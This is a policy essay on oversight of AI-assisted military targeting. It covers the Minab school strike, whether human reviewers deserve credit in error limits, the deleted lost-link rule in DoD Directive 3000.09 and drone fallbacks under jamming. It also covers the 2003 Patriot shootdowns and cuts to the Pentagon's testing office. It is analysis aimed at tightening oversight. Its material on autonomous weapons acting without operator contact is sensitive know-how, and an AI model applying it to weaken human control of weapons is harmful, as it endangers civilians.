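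Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. If nobody did, the review would have caught almost no errors of this kind, however conscientious the reviewers were. The outdated data may have mattered more than the speed of the review. The Decoder cites reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If twenty reviewers had shared that list over ten hours, they would have had 12 minutes for each target, long enough to notice a playground in a current photograph. There is no public information on how long the actual reviewers had.

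In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It called the failure reckless rather than negligent because US forces knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly.

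The accounts that describe a stale database don't mention the commander's supposed presence, so there may have been two bad inputs. In both versions, the missing step was to check the target against new information.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which killed 10 civilians. The comparison is a good reason not to treat AI as the sole cause. It also weakens the claim that human approval is a dependable safeguard, since American personnel approved those strikes too.

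Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could catch another error like the one at Minab if it compares current satellite images with the database, and repetition won't make it less careful. But it would miss the school again if it only checks one old record against another. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians has lost most of its employees and abandoned a database of records while building an AI tool to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Testers would need records of past mistakes to find out which errors reviewers miss.

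### Whether approval should earn credit

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio reported. The hearing appears to be the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates but can't pass bills. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving official or military tester, so Congress still needs to hear from people who can say how often reviewers reject Maven's nominations.

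The practical dispute is whether a programme may count on the reviewer when it sets an error limit for the software. Suppose an authority will accept attacks on no more than 0.4 percent of civilian vehicles in the town. If it counts on the reviewer to catch 80 percent of wrong nominations, the software may have a false-alarm rate of up to 2 percent, which the present drone meets. If it doesn't count on the reviewer, the software's limit is 0.4 percent, which the drone exceeds.

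The case for giving credit is that a working review saves lives, and a programme that gets no credit for it has little reason to pay for a better display, fresh imagery or a second analyst. Refusing credit could also push a force to set a higher threshold than it needs, leaving more rocket launchers able to fire. Reviewers can also have information that the software lacks, for example that a local army lent its lorries to a bus company last month.

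Sceptics can point to the military's own safety guidance, which ranks procedures and training last among the ways to reduce a hazard and gives software no credit without evidence. There is little reason to credit a tired analyst's review on easier terms. Giving credit for review is also risky because the catch rate may be overestimated. If the drone enters service on the assumption that operators catch 80 percent of its errors and they actually catch 20 percent, the force will attack 1.6 percent of civilian vehicles, four times its limit, with no change in the software.

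Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into more military settings, rather than autonomy as such. Those settings include decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). A reviewer can be right or wrong about whether a vehicle is a bus, but there may be no correct answer when the software estimates what harm is acceptable. Without one, a catch rate can't be measured, and there is no basis for crediting operator review with reducing error.

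Evidence from military use doesn't yet settle how much operator review reduces error. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose when the United States began using AI for targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. People were also reviewing targets at the time. A change in the number or type of strikes could also explain the rise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software or the review.

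The sceptics' default is better. A reviewer should earn no credit until testers have measured the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and then only as much credit as the measurement supports. Measuring it is inexpensive by the standards of weapons testing. If reviewers approve no more than 5 of 50 wrong nominations, testers can be 95 percent confident that the catch rate is above 80 percent. This test is demanding, since reviewers with a true catch rate of 90 percent would pass only about 62 percent of the time. The 50 cases should be spread over many reviewers, because one analyst's excellent results are weak evidence of how another will perform.

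The wrong nominations also have to be mixed with correct ones in realistic proportions, or the reviewers will know what to expect. A test with 50 wrong nominations would need about 125 correct ones at the drone's original threshold and more than 1,000 at the higher threshold. Better software therefore makes reviewers harder to test as well as less alert.

Some test cases should contain stale or false records, with the truth available only from another source. Testers should report the catch rate for these cases separately. A programme might then earn an 80 percent credit for misread images but none for bad data, and would have to protect against another Minab in some other way.

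Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators in service for unusual patterns of acceptance. In the town, the careful reviewer would reject about 20 of the 66.5 nominations and the hasty one about five, so a falling rejection rate could be an early warning of hasty review. It could also mean that the software had improved or that more of the vehicles were military. Airport security avoids this ambiguity by sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into X-ray scans to test whether the screener notices. A targeting system could insert known civilian vehicles in the same way, provided that engineers made sure that approving one could never trigger a weapon.

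The credit given to operator review should also be reported with the workload at which testers measured it. If a reviewer caught 80 percent of wrong nominations when a nomination arrived every nine minutes, that test does not show what percentage the reviewer would catch when one arrives every 54 seconds.

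## Changing the limits when oversight weakens

An error limit based on an operator's review has to change when that review weakens. The operator may lose radio contact with the weapon, have only seconds to decide, or face more target nominations than anyone could check. Oversight also weakens when a force cuts the staff who test its weapons independently or lets programmes skip checks. An operator notices jamming at once, but a unit may never learn that its latest software wasn't independently tested.

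### How the limit moves with the reviewer

Suppose an authority accepts an average of 3.8 wrongful attacks for every 1,000 vehicles that the hypothetical drone examines in the town. Since 950 of those vehicles are civilian, it accepts attacks on 0.4 percent of civilian vehicles. The highest false-alarm rate that the software may have is then

false-alarm limit = 0.4% / (1 − catch rate)

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm limit | False alarms per 1,000 vehicles | Trials needed with no errors |
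|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 19 | 149 |
| Hasty | 20% | 0.5% | 4.75 | 598 |
| None | 0% | 0.4% | 3.8 | 748 |

The hasty reviewer adds little protection, so the software has to be almost as good as it would with no reviewer. Small changes in the catch rate matter much more when the reviewer is good. If the careful reviewer's catch rate drops from 80 to 70 percent, the software's error limit falls by a third, to about 1.3 percent.

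Even a short loss of the radio link can break the limit on wrongful attacks. If jamming cuts the operator off from a tenth of the nominations and the drone attacks those vehicles anyway, the average rises from 3.8 wrongful attacks to 5.3, which is 40 percent over the limit.

A stricter limit doesn't improve the software, so the unit also has to raise the decision threshold. At the higher threshold with no reviewer, the drone would attack 1.9 civilian vehicles and 40 military ones. At the original threshold with the careful reviewer, it would attack 3.8 civilian vehicles and about 43 military ones. On these figures, the unit could lose its reviewer and still harm fewer civilians by raising the threshold, while missing only about three more targets. But a reviewer with fresh information can catch errors that no threshold would, such as a bus depot that an old database lists as a barracks.

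The figures for the higher threshold also need evidence. Software with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent has only a 22 percent chance of classifying 748 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. To give it a 90 percent chance of passing, testers would need about 6,400 vehicles and have to allow up to 17 false alarms. Nobody can run that test after the jamming starts. Testers should therefore record the software's score for every vehicle in the original trials, so they can calculate its error rates at several thresholds from the same data.

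Reviewer overload is harder to spot than a lost communications link. For a reviewer handling ten drones, raising the threshold would increase the time between nominations from 54 seconds to about 86. That helps, but testers measured the 80 percent catch rate with nine minutes between nominations, so the unit would also have to ground some drones, queue nominations, or apply the limit for a reviewer with a lower catch rate.

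### The lost-communications rule

The US Department of Defense once had a specific rule for when semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones, lost contact with their operators. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, these weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

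The rule was part of the definition of weapons that could skip senior review, and senior officials could still approve others. A drone that chose its own targets after losing contact would not count as semi-autonomous, but it could enter service if those officials approved it.

The sentence is missing from the 2023 directive, and officials do not appear to have explained the deletion publicly. The Department of Defense attributed the revision as a whole to advances in technology and changes in its own structure and the security environment, and said that the core of the directive was unchanged. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" prompted by the department's ten-year deadline for reissuing directives (Breaking Defense, 2023). Officials did explain some other deletions. One told a briefing attended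 by Human Rights Watch that the department had removed a reference to losing "control" of a weapon to make the directive technically accurate.

Outside experts have also said little about the missing sentence. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, went through the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* but did not mention the omission. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that the update mainly added clarity and did not make substantial changes.

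The sentence may have been deleted because it had become redundant. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it needs senior approval, much as it would have in 2012.

On the other reading, the department loosened the rule. The old sentence dealt with how engineers had to design the weapon, while the new exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function. The old rule was also easy to test, because a tester could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything the operator hadn't selected.

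The 2023 directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get more input from its operator if it can't keep within the intended time, area and other constraints. Scharre points out that the 2012 version limited only the time, and that the new wording rules out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and geography. But losing contact does not by itself breach those bounds. If officials had approved an autonomous mode for the drone, it could lose its link and keep attacking inside the town until the permitted hour ended.

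The first reading is probably closer to what the drafters intended, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon hardly changed. Deleting the sentence was still a mistake, because it set one of the few requirements in the directive that a weapon could clearly fail.

### What the weapon should do without its operator

Suppose that the drone has just started a pass over the town when jamming cuts its link for the rest of the mission. The average results depend on which fallback its designers chose:

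| Fallback | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | 19 | 47.5 |
| Abort, or hold fire until the link returns | 0 | 0 |
| Attack only 10 vehicles already approved | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Search only a fifth of the town | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Raise the threshold | 1.9 | 40 |

Aborting and holding fire look the same in the table because the link never returns. If it might return in ten minutes, holding is better, provided the drone has enough fuel and is not under fire. Both options protect civilians completely from the software's mistakes, but they also let an enemy defeat the drone with a cheap jammer, which gives an army a strong reason to want a more aggressive option.

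Limiting the drone to vehicles approved before the link failed keeps most of the benefit of review. The row in the table assumes that the careful reviewer had approved ten vehicles and that the drone finds all ten again. The main new danger is that the drone mistakes another vehicle for an approved one, for example if an approved troop carrier drives behind a building and a similar lorry comes out. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in ten seconds and 20 kilometres in twenty minutes. An approval should therefore expire within seconds for a moving vehicle and perhaps within minutes for a parked one.

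Searching a smaller area keeps the number of wrongful attacks at 3.8, but only because the drone passes fewer civilians. Those it passes face a 2 percent risk, five times the risk with the careful reviewer present. This fallback would therefore meet a limit set per mission but not one set per civilian vehicle. Limiting the search to an area without civilians would meet both. Either restriction requires the drone to know where it is, and a jammer may well disrupt satellite navigation along with the radio link.

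Restricting the type of target can reduce the false-alarm rate itself. If most of the drone's errors come from mistaking buses and lorries for troop carriers, a rule to attack only tanks would prevent most of those errors. A time limit, like a smaller search area, mainly reduces exposure.

For the drone over the town, the best default is to hold fire, except against approved vehicles that it hasn't lost sight of. For a ship's defences against missiles, the default could be to fire, because holding fire might kill the crew and there may be nothing else in the air to hit. Designers should have to choose a default for each weapon and test it. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive partly supports this. It provides for extra testing of each new or revised operating state, which would include a lost-link mode, when the director of operational testing orders it.

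The code that chooses the fallback should also be simple enough for engineers to check, and separate from the recognition software. The department's safety guide for unmanned systems has a section on "deterministic checkpoints". The drone could have such a checkpoint to block the weapon whenever the link is down and the vehicle is not on the approved list.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam drones heavily. One response is last-stage autonomy, in which an operator picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone for the final part of the flight, when jamming is often worst. *Stop Saying "AI"* by Wood and colleagues calls this "last mile targeting" and treats it separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

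Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures measure how often a drone reaches the target its operator chose. There seem to be no public figures for how often the operator chose wrongly or the software switched to another object.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators still chose the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate by themselves. This autonomy was much safer there than it would be in a town, because aircraft parked on a military airfield are easy to recognise and few of the large objects around them are civilian.

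Other weapons may have gone further. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose its own targets where jammers block radio control. Just Security also describes a 2021 UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously.

These cases involve different error rates. Last-stage guidance that follows one chosen vehicle for ten seconds can fail mainly by losing track of it. Software that looks for a new target after losing contact can make every mistake in the drone's confusion matrix. A supplier could describe both as "resistant to jamming", so an authority should give them separate limits and approve them separately.

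Both armies also counter jamming without relying on autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but it keeps the operator's review in place, so the looser software limit can still apply.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries lost several layers of oversight at the same time. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working.

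A crew with better communications might have caught the error. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

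Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that units had by then put their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, an officer gave the order to ready the launchers. The system was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Standby was a sensible fallback, but its safety also depended on the firing mode, which the crew had overlooked.

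The Defense Science Board's review shows why the error rate over Iraq needed to be so low. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18 percent of the eleven objects in this count that Patriots fired at. If the batteries had kept the same false-alarm rate but Iraq had launched only two missiles, half of the objects they fired at would have been friendly.

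Patriot's designers built it mainly for a war with many more enemy missiles and aircraft. In that war, a crew that lost contact with its headquarters might reasonably have followed the system's advice to fire. In the Iraq war, a crew that lost contact should have been much slower to fire at anything that could have been an aircraft.

### Cuts at the testing office

Crews depend on other people to find such faults before a war. In the United States, the most independent of these people work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its non-statutory and redundant functions and reduce its staff. GAO reported on the results in June 2026.

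The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support, according to Military Times (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The office's oversight list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for years, but fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each civilian position, compared with 2.1 before the order.

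The list shrank partly for reasons other than the cuts. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and that the office had decided others no longer needed its oversight. The cuts more clearly strained the remaining staff, who told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

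Fast-track projects are the biggest gap in oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway lets programmes skip some of the usual acquisition steps, and by February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A service might use it to buy a weapon like the invented drone, which is cheap and full of new software.

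In his order, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and claimed that the changes would make the forces more lethal and efficient. Congress had asked the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but had not received the report by May 2026. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter that the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website. Those reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn that a weapon had performed badly.

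GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. This is weak evidence that none did, because fewer people are looking for such faults and there are fewer public reports.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's leaders regard delay as a danger. In a November 2025 speech reported by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, published an AI strategy in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and calls for giving troops the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

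This is partly right, because a slow test can get people killed. Suppose a new version of the drone's software would halve its false-alarm rate to 1 percent. If a unit flies one mission a day over the town, a 30-day delay for testing means 285 extra false alarms, and the careful reviewer would let 57 of them through.

But checking 748 stored pictures of different vehicles takes very little computer time if testers have collected and labelled them in advance. Obtaining realistic data is the slow part, and cutting testing staff will not speed it up. Fast updates also spread a bad version quickly through the whole fleet. The strategy calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but has no comparable requirement for wrongful attacks.

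Later orders applied the same reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo telling reviewers to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. The memo also made a counter-drone task force the repository for shared hazard assessments, which should save the services from repeating each other's safety work. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version, issued in November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections concerned the routing of legal reviews.

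Recording the harm from delay is a good idea, because reviewers seldom see that harm. But an official who refuses a request now has to be reported, and there is no sign of an equivalent record for an approval that goes wrong. This will probably make reviewers approve more requests, including some they should refuse. A fairer rule would record the harm from both delays and approvals, and later compare the two.

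The Cipher Brief reports that in February 2026 US border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a Pentagon laser at metallic party balloons they mistook for drug-cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the aviation regulator, which briefly closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. There is no indication that AI chose the targets, but the mistake shows that a counter-drone system near an airport needs a stricter false-alarm limit than one on an empty range.

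### Waivers

An urgent waiver openly removes oversight, and the 2023 directive made one easier to request. The 2012 text let the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The new text replaced "and" with "or", so Scharre infers that any one of the approving officials can now ask alone. The 2012 waiver clause also explicitly kept the legal review. The 2023 clause doesn't, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon.

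No public record of these waivers seems to exist, so it is hard to say how the department uses them. They may have been rare because only weapons that require senior review need a waiver, and such reviews were rare. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

The January strategy allows broader waivers. It set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on its face the board could waive the directive's testing rules as well as its senior review. It isn't public whether the board has done so or would consider weapons policy within its remit. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and, under the directive, also oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous weapons,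 so one office is responsible for both setting error limits and removing obstacles to speed.

A waiver can be justified. If rockets are killing soldiers every day, a commander may reasonably accept a drone that has passed 50 trials instead of 149. The waiver should state the error rate the evidence supports, restrict where the unit may use the drone, and expire on a fixed date unless testers complete the missing trials.

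### Whether weaker oversight raises the error rate or hides it

At first, weaker oversight mostly makes errors harder to detect. Cutting a tester's job doesn't immediately change the software, so if the drone wrongly nominated 2 percent of civilian vehicles as targets before the cut, it still will afterwards, but the force will be less likely to know.

Weaker oversight can raise the error rate that a force accepts, even if nobody changes the written limit. Suppose the limit stays at 2 percent, but testers have time for only 50 vehicles instead of 149, and a drone passes if it raises no false alarms. A drone with a true false-alarm rate of 4 percent would pass the 149-vehicle test about 0.2 percent of the time and the 50-vehicle test 13 percent of the time. Fifty trials without an error support only a limit of about 5.8 percent, so the force would in effect be enforcing that limit. Suppliers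 would also learn that weaker software can pass.

The testing office doesn't run most trials itself, so cuts to the office may not have shortened any particular test, and the services' own test agencies could still do careful work. But the office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and can object to a plan with too few trials. A service that wants its weapon quickly has less reason to object. The available evidence shows that oversight has weakened. It is reasonable to infer that the Pentagon now accepts higher error rates, but nobody outside it can confirm this without seeing the rates.

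A force can also decide openly to accept more errors. That would be better than letting the error rate rise without a decision, because commanders could plan for the higher rate and Congress could dispute it. The January strategy accepts more risk in general terms but gives no figure, so it offers neither advantage.

### When to retest, tighten the limit or withdraw

Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding but does not specify how large a change must be to require more testing. It also relies heavily on the testing office, which sets the standards for collecting data after fielding and directs much of the retesting. The cuts to that office therefore weaken the part of the oversight system that should detect other failures.

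For the drone, an authority could write the triggers down before fielding:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or compresses the model, or fits a new camera | Keep the old version until the new one passes the full test |
| The unit moves to a new town or season, or the enemy changes its paint or decoys | Suspend autonomous attacks and retest in the new conditions |
| Military vehicles become rarer | Recalculate precision and raise the threshold |
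| The reviewer's workload rises above the tested level, or the catch rate falls | Tighten the false-alarm limit using the formula |
| The link fails | Switch to the tested fallback |
| No independent tester can check the system | Stop extending its approval |

Some of these changes are easy to detect. The drone should nominate about 66 vehicles in every 1,000, so a jump to 100 would be a good reason to investigate, though it might only mean an enemy column had arrived.

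A falling catch rate is harder to see, but the unit can detect it by inserting known civilian vehicles into the reviewer's queue. Suppose it inserts ten per shift and tightens the limit if the reviewer approves five or more. A reviewer with an 80 percent catch rate would trigger the rule by chance in about 3 percent of shifts, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 20 percent would trigger it in more than 99 percent. The test works only if the inserted vehicles are as hard to recognise as the software's real mistakes.

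Any commander should be able to tighten a limit at once, by raising the threshold or grounding the drone. Only the authority that set the limit should be able to loosen it, and only with new test results, because a unit under pressure will always have a reason to want more targets.

The force should withdraw the drone when no threshold would keep it both useful and within its limit. It should also do so, at least temporarily, after a wrongful attack that nobody can explain, because the rest of the fleet may repeat the mistake the next day. The unit should then go back to whatever it used before, which is possible only if the force has kept the people and equipment to do the job without the drone.
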